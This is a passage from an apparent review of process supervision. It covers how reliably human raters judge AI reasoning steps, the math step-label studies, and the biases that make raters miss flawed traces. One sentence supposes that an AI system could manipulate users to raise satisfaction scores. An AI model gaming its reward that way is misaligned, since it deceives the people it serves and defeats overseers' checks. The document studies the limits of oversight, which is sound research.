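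Among 485 online workers, the habit correlated with accuracy at .18, against .12 for word count. In the Good Judgment Project, a larger tournament with more skilled forecasters, the correlation was .32. Forecasters there also ticked a box when they thought they had used the habit. In the one year that allows a comparison, the program's scores for the text correlated with accuracy better than the forecasters' ticks did (.33 against .15). But Karvetski and colleagues averaged each forecaster's rationale scores over at least ten questions, and a rater would learn less from a single rationale.

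American intelligence agencies have raters grade real reports against official standards of good analysis, but much less is known about whether those grades track accuracy. Marcoci (2019) concluded from hypothetical cases that reliable grading takes at least three raters. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, writes that outsiders do not know how reliable the official rating method is on real reports, and asks whether it is valid at all. Agencies have also judged reports by their accuracy and by whether they made a difference to a decision maker. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, finds faults in all three tests. Intelligence reports are more like policy forecasts or research plans than logic puzzles are, so this gap in knowledge matters for the uses of process supervision that its advocates care about most.

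### Judging people on process or on results

Psychologists have also tested what happens when people know in advance how others will judge them. Under process accountability, people expect to explain how they reached a judgment, while under outcome accountability they expect to be judged on its outcome. Choosing between the two is the closest human parallel to a developer's choice of training signal.

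Most laboratory experiments favour process accountability, according to the review in Sluga's *Hour of Judgment* (2021). In 1996, for example, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people judged probabilities more accurately under process accountability than under outcome accountability. Simonson and Staw also reported that people who expected to explain their process put less additional money into failing projects, but a later attempt to replicate this finding failed.

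The benefit also depends on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, had people judge cases from several cues. Process accountability improved their judgments when the effects of the cues simply added up, but this advantage disappeared when the effect of one cue depended on another. De Langhe and colleagues explain that process accountability helps people analyse cues separately but does not help them judge a case by comparing it with ones they remember. The experiments in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* covered both kinds of task and found no benefit in either. Sluga adds that outcome accountability does better when the process standard is wrong for the task.

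Most of these experiments took place in a single session. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports one that ran for ten months as part of the Good Judgment Project. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to work for an accuracy score, a process score or an equal mix of the two. Everyone first took the same training in good forecasting practice.

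Half of the process score came from behaviour that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, about eleven trained raters scored each explanation on how useful it was for their own forecasts and how well it applied the training. They did not see who had written the explanation or what probability the writer had given.

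Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities someone gives and what happens. If a forecaster gives 75% to the option that happens and 25% to the only other one, the score is $(1-0.75)^2 + (0-0.25)^2 = 0.125$. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2.

| What the group worked for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often reading an explanation led a rater to change their own forecast |
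|---|---|---|
| Process score | .330 | 10.6% |
| Equal mix | .297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy score | .277 | 8.2% |

On a question with two options, someone who always gave 59% to the correct option would score about .330, and someone who always gave 63% would score about .277. The difference is modest, but it grew over the season. It was smaller for individual forecasters than for the group averages, and the individual difference was not reliable on a second measure of accuracy.

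The process group's explanations were the most persuasive but no more helpful than the other groups'. When raters changed a forecast after reading an explanation, they improved it 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group the writer came from.

The raters also gave the process group higher scores than the accuracy group, by .17 on a five-point scale. According to the paper's appendix, this was because the process group wrote longer explanations that used more concepts from the training. After the researchers adjusted for both, the difference fell to .01. Still, across all the forecasters, people with higher ratings tended to have better Brier scores, with an absolute correlation of .27.

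The ratings carried information about who forecast well, yet the group that worked for high ratings forecast worst. A likely explanation is that good forecasters tend to write fuller rationales, so fullness is a sign of skill, but people who write more because raters reward it don't become more skilled by doing so. Figures from Karvetski and colleagues for the whole project fit this. Process accountability added about 21 words to a rationale and .04 standard deviations to accuracy, whereas working in a team added about 9 words and .18 standard deviations.

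The comparison may have been unfair to process accountability. The researchers tried only one process score, and they concede that other guidelines might have worked better. For the first three months, the process group saw only examples of good explanations, and it got scores from the raters after that. The sample feedback letter in the appendix also tells process-group forecasters that the researchers will judge them on accuracy. If the real letters had the same wording, the groups would have been less distinct. But earlier experiments had shown that training in the guidelines improved accuracy, and forecasters who reported using more of them were more accurate in all three groups.

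The setting is a more serious limitation, because forecasters had more than 130 questions with clear answers, most of which arrived within months, so they had many chances to learn from results. Advocates of process supervision would also use outcomes in that setting. The experiment does not show which group would have done better on thirty-year forecasts, where accuracy scores would come too late for anyone to learn from them. No kind of accountability reliably improves performance on hard questions either. In the experiments reported in *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), accountability generally did not help on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made performance worse.

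### When approval carried information

None of these experiments gave feedback on results to some raters and withheld it from others, so none tested whether feedback makes raters better, as people who set up ratings often assume. The raters in the forecasting tournament could learn from their own results as forecasters, and their ratings correlated with accuracy. But the raters in Marcoci and colleagues' study had no training or feedback, and their choices correlated with accuracy at least as strongly, on problems that many of them could probably solve. Feedback may matter more when raters can't work out the answer, but that is an inference.

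The case for specific criteria is a little stronger. A program that checked for one well-chosen habit could partly predict who would forecast well, without access to the results. But no experiment here had raters judge the same reasoning both by a specific criterion and by general impression, so the advantage over general approval is also inferred. And people who follow a specific criterion that is wrong for the task do worse than people who simply try to get the right answer.

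The experiments more directly support one condition, that the people being judged should not be able to tailor their reasoning to the judge. Sluga describes work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked people for their positions on controversial issues. They moved towards the views of the person they would have to answer to when they knew those views, and thought about the issue in a more complex and self-critical way when they didn't. *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* found that people predicted others' behaviour more accurately if they learned before seeing the evidence, rather than after, that they would have to justify themselves.

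In many of the laboratory experiments that favoured accountability, participants were not told the judge's views. The forecasters in the tournament's process group had guidelines, monthly scores and examples of explanations that raters had liked. Process supervision is closer to the tournament in this respect, because training on raters' verdicts repeatedly shows a model what they approve of.

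## Collecting step labels and what they achieved in mathematics

Researchers first collected step labels on a large scale in mathematics, where they could test raters on problems with known solutions. The two founding studies were by Uesato and colleagues, who used school arithmetic problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues, who used competition problems in 2023. Current models solve nearly all of these problems, but anyone designing a labelling task today still has to decide what raters see, what they mark, which solutions they review and whom to hire.

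### Marking the first mistake

Uesato and colleagues took their problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers. A rater saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. The researchers then labelled the steps before it "correct" and the rest "incorrect".

Stopping at the first mistake saves work and spares raters from judging the steps that build on it, which have no clear right label. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical solution that finds x = 2 when x is really 3, then makes no further errors in its algebra with the 2. One rater could reasonably call the later steps correct, and another could call them wrong.

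At first the researchers also asked raters to rewrite the mistaken step. They stopped, partly because raters stuck too closely to the reference solution even when the model was following a different valid route. The researchers also had no easy way to measure whether two raters' corrections agreed.

Only 21 of the 91 people who applied to be raters passed the entry test. The test used solutions in which three of the researchers had agreed on the first mistake, and candidates had to label at least three out of four correctly. The researchers later removed another four raters, who agreed with others on fewer than 75% of the problems that two people had labelled. The researchers checked the disputed cases and found that these four had usually just made errors. Removing them reduced the labelled training data by 21%, leaving 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. A developer who plans a similar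 project should expect losses on this scale, even with an entry test.

### Where the raters disagreed

The remaining raters agreed on the first mistake in 92% of the training solutions that two people had labelled. Raw agreement can mislead, because raters who use one label nearly all the time will agree often by accident. Two people who each approve 95% of traces at random will agree on about 90% of them. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa,

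$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the raters used each label just as often but assigned it at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For locating the first mistake, kappa was .915. That is slightly flattering, since the researchers had used the same problems to decide which raters to drop.

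When Uesato and colleagues evaluated their finished models, they gave raters only solutions with right answers and compared the raters' verdicts on whether the whole trace was correct. Agreement was still 87%, but kappa fell to .34. The researchers explain that a solution with a wrong answer often contains one clear mistake, while a flaw in a solution with a right answer can be more subtle. Raters therefore agree poorly on the solutions for which process supervision most needs step labels, since an answer key already rejects those with wrong answers.

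These disagreements explain the wide ranges in the published trace-error rates. One of the better models had a trace error of 3.5%, averaged over two raters, but 0.5% if both had to object and 6.5% if one objection was enough. Out of 200 solutions, both raters rejected roughly one, and only one rater rejected roughly twelve more.

Some of the objections were also trivial. The researchers printed five rejected solutions, picked at random from another model's output. In one, which adds up the fish two people caught, the rater objected to a blank line before the final answer. The researchers considered that solution correct.

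### What the labels added in arithmetic

The researchers had each model write 96 solutions per problem, then picked one either by majority voting (taking a random solution from among those with the most common answer) or by a reward model's scores. The table gives the main results. The low end of the range for trace error counts an error only when both raters object, and the high end counts one when either does.

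| How the model learned | How the researchers picked a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right final answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitated human-written solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Rewarded for right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitated human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
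| Imitated human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitated human-written solutions, then rewarded for right final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitated human-written solutions, then trained on process reward model scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Final-answer error was similar under both kinds of supervision, at 23.5% and 22.3% in the first two rows. The model in the first row had seen only five worked examples and otherwise learned from final answers alone, so a developer who wants only correct answers can train on final answers, which are much cheaper to collect.

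The trace errors differed more. Uesato and colleagues report 12.4% for the best model trained directly on final answers and 3.8% for the best process-based method. Raters sometimes disagreed, but the first figure is at least three times the second whether a trace counts as wrong when one rater objects or only when two do. But the model with the 12.4% error rate had not learned from the human-written solutions. A model that first imitated those solutions and then trained on final answers reached 3.7% when an outcome reward model picked its solutions, so rewarding final answers does not have to harm a model's reasoning if the model has first learned from good examples.

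Most of these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the raters' step labels, because "process-based" training here included imitating complete human solutions. The closest test is between the fourth and fifth rows, where two reward models scored the same model's solutions. Trace error was 3.5% with the reward model trained on step labels and 4.4% with the other, a difference much smaller than the disagreement between raters.

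The step labels may have added so little because the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps without them. It was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a reward model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other domains, a bad step may improve the measured outcome, as when a system manipulates its users and they report being more satisfied.

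### Three labels and 800,000 judgments

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels. Their problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems with answers that a program can check, and the models they trained were versions of GPT-4. They released the labels as PRM800K, a public dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The researchers did not show raters a reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route to the answer. They did show raters the correct final answer, which they thought would help raters clear up their own misunderstandings. One of the three labels was neutral, which let the researchers decide later whether to count doubtful steps as good or bad.

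In the first phase, raters compared several possible versions of each step and wrote their own if all of them were bad. The resulting solutions often contained long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made no progress. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, raters went through complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

The researchers also chose which solutions to label. In each of ten rounds, they selected solutions that their latest process reward model scored highly but whose final answers were wrong. The reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these, so it could usually learn something from a rater's label. In a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated that this kind of selection made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. As a result of the selection, only 14% of the labelled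 solutions reached the correct answer. A reward model can therefore learn relatively little from PRM800K about solutions like Tyrion's, which reach the right answer by a wrong step.

The researchers kept checking raters' work after the initial screening test. Every round contained 10 to 20 problems for which they had already decided which steps a rater could reasonably mark as incorrect. They used the results to remove raters whose work had become less accurate and to write teaching material about common mistakes.

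### What the reward model could do

Scoring a solution by the product of its step probabilities slightly penalises long solutions. If every step has a probability of 0.98, a solution with ten steps scores 0.82 and one with thirty steps scores 0.55. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step probability as the score, and counting neutral steps as bad. These choices made little difference, and the results were all between 77.4% and 78.2%.

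The best-known result in "Let's Verify Step by Step" is that its process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 problems held out of training, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each problem. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the process reward model clearly beat both. Its lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

The researchers repeated the test on 234 questions from recent American exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, which the models could not have seen in training. With 100 solutions per question, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The process reward model's lead over the outcome reward model was large in calculus (86.7% against 68.9%) and small on the competition questions (53.2% against 49.1%). In calculus, chemistry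 and physics, the outcome reward model did worse than majority voting.

These two reward models differed in their training solutions as well as their kind of label, so the researchers also trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels. The models trained on step labels performed better at every amount of data tested. The large process reward model supplied the labels because hiring people to label everything again would have cost too much. The experiment is good evidence that reward models learn more from step labels than from labels on whole solutions, but it did not test human judgment directly.

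All of these scores also count right final answers. Lightman and colleagues did not report how many of the chosen solutions contained a wrong step, so the 78.2% is not evidence about trace error. They do give examples of mistakes that the process reward model missed. In one, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags then have the same contents. The model's solution counts five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour, and answers 1/6. But after Alice's move Bob has two balls of the colour she gave him, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The faulty step sounds reasonable, but checking the final answer against an answer key would have caught the error.

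The two founding studies seem to conflict over whether process supervision improves final answers. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of labelling explains the difference. In their smaller experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which fits the earlier result. Process supervision then did better as the number of labels increased. When OpenAI announced the work, it acknowledged that it was unknown whether this would also happen outside mathematics.

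### Raters who knew the answer

In both studies, the raters knew the right answer. If the answer is 14 and a solution ends in 12, a rater knows the solution contains a mistake and keeps looking until they find it. Most of the solutions in PRM800K ended in a wrong answer, so for those the raters' task was closer to locating a known mistake than to deciding whether there was one.

There is some direct evidence that raters need reference solutions and answers. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba hired people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics to find the first mistake in solutions to problems of up to olympiad level. Although the raters did not have to solve the problems themselves, they told the researchers that they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve one, and this made their labels slower and worse. The researchers then gave them reference solutions and answers, and instructed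 them to keep checking every step.

None of these teams measured how accurate the same raters were with and without the answer. What their labels do establish is that carefully screened people, who know the answer and can be tested on problems with agreed mistakes, locate errors well enough to train a useful reward model. With a thirty-year policy forecast, there would be no known answer and no agreed mistakes. (Knowing the answer can also distort a judgment, which is a separate problem.)

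### Harder problems, less agreement

Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three raters, adding a fourth and a fifth if needed, until three agreed on where the first mistake was or that there was none. They discarded the solutions on which no three raters agreed, about 30% of the total. The table covers the remaining 3,400.

| Source of the problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | First three raters agreed, solution with a mistake | First three raters agreed, solution without one |
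|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| Competition problems (MATH) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

As the problems got harder, more of the right answers rested on wrong steps, which makes step labels more necessary, and the raters agreed less often, which makes the labels harder to get. The true agreement must have been lower than the table shows, because it leaves out the most disputed solutions.

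Automatic labels are cheaper than human ones, but they don't yet replace them here. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model trained on machine-made "pseudo-labels" was very poor at locating the mistakes in these solutions.

Open models from 2024 wrote the solutions, so the percentages in the second column should not be applied to current models. Later work with stronger models suggests that the gap between right answers and sound reasoning depends a lot on the model. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts check the proofs behind right answers to recent competition problems. Requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 8% but lowered that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%, although the two had similar scores on answers alone.

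Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, found gaps of this kind among smaller open models. Two models each answered 63.6% of the MATH problems correctly, but the reasoning in their most confident solutions differed in quality by 16.5 points out of 100. Another language model scored the reasoning, and its scores on a five-point scale were within one point of human ratings 78% of the time. That agreement is too loose to settle small differences, though a 16.5-point difference is not small. A developer therefore cannot estimate a model's trace error from its accuracy or from another model's trace error, and needs people to check a sample of its traces.

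### Experts grading proofs

Many advanced problems ask for a proof rather than a final answer that can be checked against a reference. Expert judgment is often the only way to check these proofs, and a fair amount of data now exists on how well experts agree.

Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges mark 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Each judge had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. The judges had official solutions where these existed and, for most of the project, a model's list of possible gaps in the proof. They could decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

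If both judges have the same error rate $p$ and make their errors independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904,$$

which gives $p$ of about 5%. Dekoninck and colleagues take this as a sign of low noise. The assumption of independence is doubtful, however. They also found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof, and an error that is easy to overlook is one that both judges will sometimes miss. Those cases count as agreement, so the real error rate is probably above 5%. Better instructions would not help much with oversights either.

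Agreement drops when experts have to say more than "correct" or "incorrect". In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 American olympiad, and two experts graded 48 of these solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.76. This agreement is respectable, but the experts had a reference solution and a marking scheme, which is about as much help as a grader can get.

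The same work included a second check, in which a language model inserted the errors to produce a particular grade for each solution. Two experts graded a sample of 50. Their grades never differed by more than one point, but for about 17% of the solutions, the experts' grade was more than one point away from the intended one. The errors may have been more or less serious than intended, or both experts may have missed some of them.

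At research level, experts agree much more on whether a solution reaches the correct result than on the quality of its reasoning. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several mathematicians graded solutions to the same 18 questions against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic and 68.9% of the time on whether it showed mathematical insight. Each question's main grader knew its subject better than the other graders did, so specialists might agree more often.

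*GTBench* (2026) has a similar result for graduate-level graph theory, though it compares experts with a model judge. They put GPT-5's accuracy at 81% and 82% respectively, yet on one topic they classified the same wrong answers as different kinds of error. A step label identifies where the reasoning fails, so it is closer to the "incorrect logic" question than to the "end result" question. A developer should therefore expect agreement nearer to 67% than to 94% on work this difficult.

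### Valid reasoning and better reasoning

Outside mathematics, raters may agree that a trace is acceptable but disagree about which of two traces is better. In *Long Listening Thoughts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason about sounds and asked twelve graduate students to inspect a sample of the training traces. For each item, the rater listened to a clip, read a question with the correct answer marked, and compared a short trace with an extended version of it. Two students rated each item.

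The raters agreed 94% of the time on whether a trace was logically valid, but kappa was −0.03. They had called nearly every trace valid, so they would have agreed about as often by chance. The 94% agreement therefore does not show that they could tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning.

When the raters had to choose the better trace, they agreed 50% of the time, with a kappa of −0.09. They preferred the extended version in 65% of their choices. Two people who each picked it 65% of the time at random would agree on about 55% of items, so the raters agreed no more often than chance would predict. There were at most 48 such items, too few to rule out some weak agreement. Kim and colleagues treat the 65% as a general tendency, not a consensus, which seems right. A reward model trained on these choices could learn that people somewhat prefer longer traces, but hardly anything about which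 particular trace is better.

The raters disagreed even on whether a trace mentioned sounds that had no basis in the clip, a more factual question that anyone can check by listening again. Both raters reported such a sound in 5% of traces, and at least one did in 26%. As with the arithmetic traces, the estimated error rate depends mostly on whether one rater's objection is enough to count as an error, so a developer should choose a rule before collecting the labels and publish the figures under both rules.

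## What raters miss and what sways them

Raters can agree and still all be wrong if the same feature of a trace misleads them. Hiring a second rater doesn't fix this, so a developer needs to know which features mislead raters. Psychologists studied several of these features long before language models existed, and more recent experiments have had people read model reasoning that contains known errors.

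### Knowing how it turned out

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short medical cases. In one, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. The man recovers in one version and dies in another. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man recovered and −0.05 when he died. Judging the same decision as better or worse depending on how it turned out is called outcome bias.

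The students already knew the odds, so the result gave them no evidence about whether the doctor had chosen well. Baron and Hershey grant that results are often informative, because a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when we don't know what the decision maker knew. They suspect that people apply this rule even where it doesn't hold, and that after a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death seems like a stronger argument than it was beforehand.

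Each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably hid some of the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023) therefore showed each of 692 online participants only one version of the heart case. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome ought to count. The 44 who thought it shouldn't still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96), although the size of that gap is uncertain with so few people. Baron and Hershey's students also showed the bias despite being reminded to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision. A developer therefore can't rely on telling raters to ignore the result.

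In mathematics, a wrong final answer proves that some step is wrong, so a rater who sees one is right to check the steps more closely. A right answer doesn't prove that every step is right, so a rater who relaxes after seeing one may pass a faulty step. A policy forecast or a research plan is more like the heart operation, because it can be well reasoned and still fail through bad luck.

### A conclusion the reader already believes

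Raters who don't have the answer still have opinions about what it should be, and these can sway how they judge the reasoning. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked students to assume that a short passage was true and decide whether a conclusion followed from it. One argument was roughly this: no addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises could also hold if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. In the first experiment, 92% of students accepted such invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

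In the third experiment, the instructions told students twice to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. The 32 students accepted the following shares of the arguments:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 91% | 53% |
| Invalid argument | 67% | 6% |

The students responded to logic, since they accepted more valid than invalid arguments whether or not the conclusion was believable. But they accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones. The stricter instructions seem to have done little, because students in the second experiment, which lacked them, had accepted 66% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

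Evans and colleagues also recorded how students explained their answers. Of the 48 students who gave explanations in the second experiment, 29 correctly accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. Of those 29, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected the argument. Some of the explanations may be rationalisations, but the contrast suggests that people who go back to the premises can avoid being swayed by an unbelievable conclusion.

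A believable conclusion might make people readier to accept any argument, or it might make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of valid arguments that people accept, $F$ is the share of invalid arguments they accept, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses has a $d'$ of 0. For the table above, $d'$ is about 0.9 for believable conclusions and 1.6 for unbelievable ones, which would mean that believable conclusions also made the students less discerning. However, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and allowed for differences between people and between problems. They found that believability generally changes how ready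 people are to accept an argument and not how well they discriminate, though this varied with people's reasoning ability.

If that holds for reasoning traces, raters will be too lenient with traces that reach the conclusion they expect and too harsh with traces that reach a surprising one. They could still rank traces with the same conclusion reliably, because the conclusion would shift all the ratings in the same direction. The harshness matters most in research, where a model's most valuable results may be the ones raters find hard to believe.

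### Disagreeing with the verdict

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with model reasoning in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some traces unaltered and planted one error in each of the others by deleting a step the verdict depended on, rewriting a step to contradict the rest, or adding a detail found in neither the picture nor the text. Half of the verdicts matched the label human annotators had given the situation. The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

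| Trace | Workers who reported an error, all verdicts | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict didn't match the label, workers reported more errors in every kind of trace, including the clean ones, but showed no sign of getting better at telling flawed traces from clean ones. Their sensitivity ($d'$) to contradictions was about 1.9 when the verdict matched the label and 1.5 when it didn't. For missing steps, it was about 1.3 and 0.6. Each estimate rests on only about a hundred flawed and a hundred clean traces, so the drop may be due to chance.

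Workers may have been right to object to some of the clean traces. A trace that argues for the wrong moral verdict presumably contains a mistake, even if it has none of the three planted errors. The workers also answered only yes or no, so some who "detected" a contradiction may have been objecting to something else. The column for matching verdicts is probably the better guide to what they noticed, and it shows that they reported only about half of the planted contradictions and invented details.

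Trust correlated at .82 with agreement and at −.45 with reporting an error. Park and colleagues take this to mean that people's trust follows the verdict more than the reasoning. The negative correlation is partly desirable, since people who find an error should trust the system less. More worryingly, people who missed a planted error gave almost the same ratings as people who had read clean traces. On seven-point scales, the first group averaged 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, and the second averaged 4.21 and 3.23, so neither was especially trusting.

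### Steps that are missing

People reported far fewer missing steps than contradictions or invented details. A careful reader can find a contradiction in the text, but to notice a missing step they have to know what should have been there. Step labelling may make this harder, because raters judge the steps a model wrote and can at best mark down the step that relied on the missing one.

The 39% figure may exaggerate the problem. People often leave premises out of ordinary arguments, and Park and colleagues allow that some workers may have found the deleted step too obvious to mention. Those workers would have considered the trace terse rather than wrong. Process supervision needs a rule for omitted steps, because a rater who fills a gap without noticing it will approve a trace that a stricter rater would reject.

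Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check unaltered traces from six models. The true rate is uncertain because the same checking instructions produced false alarms on 20% of clean traces. If omissions are anywhere near as common as the check suggests, raters will most often encounter the kind of error they are worst at finding.

### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how sure the traces sounded. They swapped in words such as "might" and "perhaps" to make a hedged version and phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" to make a confident one, and checked that the versions were about equally long. Workers reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged traces, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Trust ratings hardly changed (2.56, 2.70 and 2.70).

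The researchers describe this as confident wording making raters miss errors. But the percentages seem to pool clean traces with flawed ones, so confident wording may also have prevented some false alarms. People may object less to a confident writer whether or not the trace contains errors. Either explanation is bad for step labels, because two traces with the same content would get different ratings.

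### The layout people prefer

A developer can choose how a trace looks, and the obvious way is to ask raters what they find clearest. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared people's preferences with their performance. Fifty volunteers from university classes read GPT-5 solutions in six formats. The problems were school arithmetic, factual questions that combine several sources, and logic puzzles. Some solutions contained one planted error, and the volunteers had to find the step where it occurred.

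| Format | Preferred overall | Located the planted error | Reported an error in a correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, without worked steps | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning picked by majority vote, with the level of agreement shown | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
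| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Plans were the most popular format, but people reading them located only 57.1% of the errors, against 95.5% in plain steps. The volunteers most often named subproblems as the best format for locating errors. They found 90.5% of the errors in that format, nearly as many as in plain steps, but they also reported errors in 20.8% of the correct traces. A developer who used subproblems would lose few true detections but would collect more false objections to good steps.

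These differences could shrink in a larger experiment. Each volunteer checked each format once, so a few people account for the gap in false alarms. Everyone also saw the same problem in all six formats, which may have made an altered step stand out. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats, so the percentages don't all come from the same mix of problems.

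The false alarms are a slight reason to doubt Stuhlmüller and Byun's plan to break long tasks into short ones, but the solutions here averaged fewer than four steps, so there was little to gain from dividing them further. We can't tell from this experiment whether subproblems would help with a trace of two hundred steps.

Visible structure also did little to show readers which steps mattered. When the volunteers picked the step that led most directly to the answer, their agreement ranged from .11 to .37 on a scale similar to kappa, and it was lowest for templates and subproblems. A developer who wants to weight steps by importance shouldn't expect raters to supply the weights. Spending money on legibility is safer. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) found that people judged arguments less accurately when the text was hard to read, although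 the researchers had predicted otherwise.

### Knowing the subject

Raters who can't solve a problem may judge a solution by how well it reads. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates who had taken or were taking a course on digital circuits to compare three models' answers to ten questions on the subject. On seven questions, no model matched the official solution, but 68% of the students' judgments on those questions called a wrong answer correct.

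One question showed a counter, a circuit that steps through a series of numbers. This one was wired unusually, to run through 0, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4 before returning to 0. Two of the models described an ordinary counter that runs from 0 to 7, and the third described one that stops at 5. To catch these mistakes, a student had to trace the signals through the diagram. It was much easier to judge the explanations alone, which were fluent and read like a textbook.

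The 68% probably overstates how badly the students judged. On two of the seven questions, the models designed circuits that worked but broke a wiring rule, and the researchers counted these as wrong. The students also chose which models to compare and knew their names, so a model's reputation may have influenced them. Another model, Perplexity, graded the answers against the official solutions. But students could reject both answers, and they usually didn't.

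Thota and colleagues had no experts to compare with the students. The logic teachers in Marcoci and colleagues' study beat novices overall but not on the problem about flying licences, and even Dekoninck and colleagues' olympiad-level judges overlooked errors in proofs. Expertise evidently helps, perhaps partly because an expert can work out a step independently and compare. But it doesn't ensure that experts read every line with equal care, and they may be tempted to skip the check when they recognise a method.

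### Whether model judges do better

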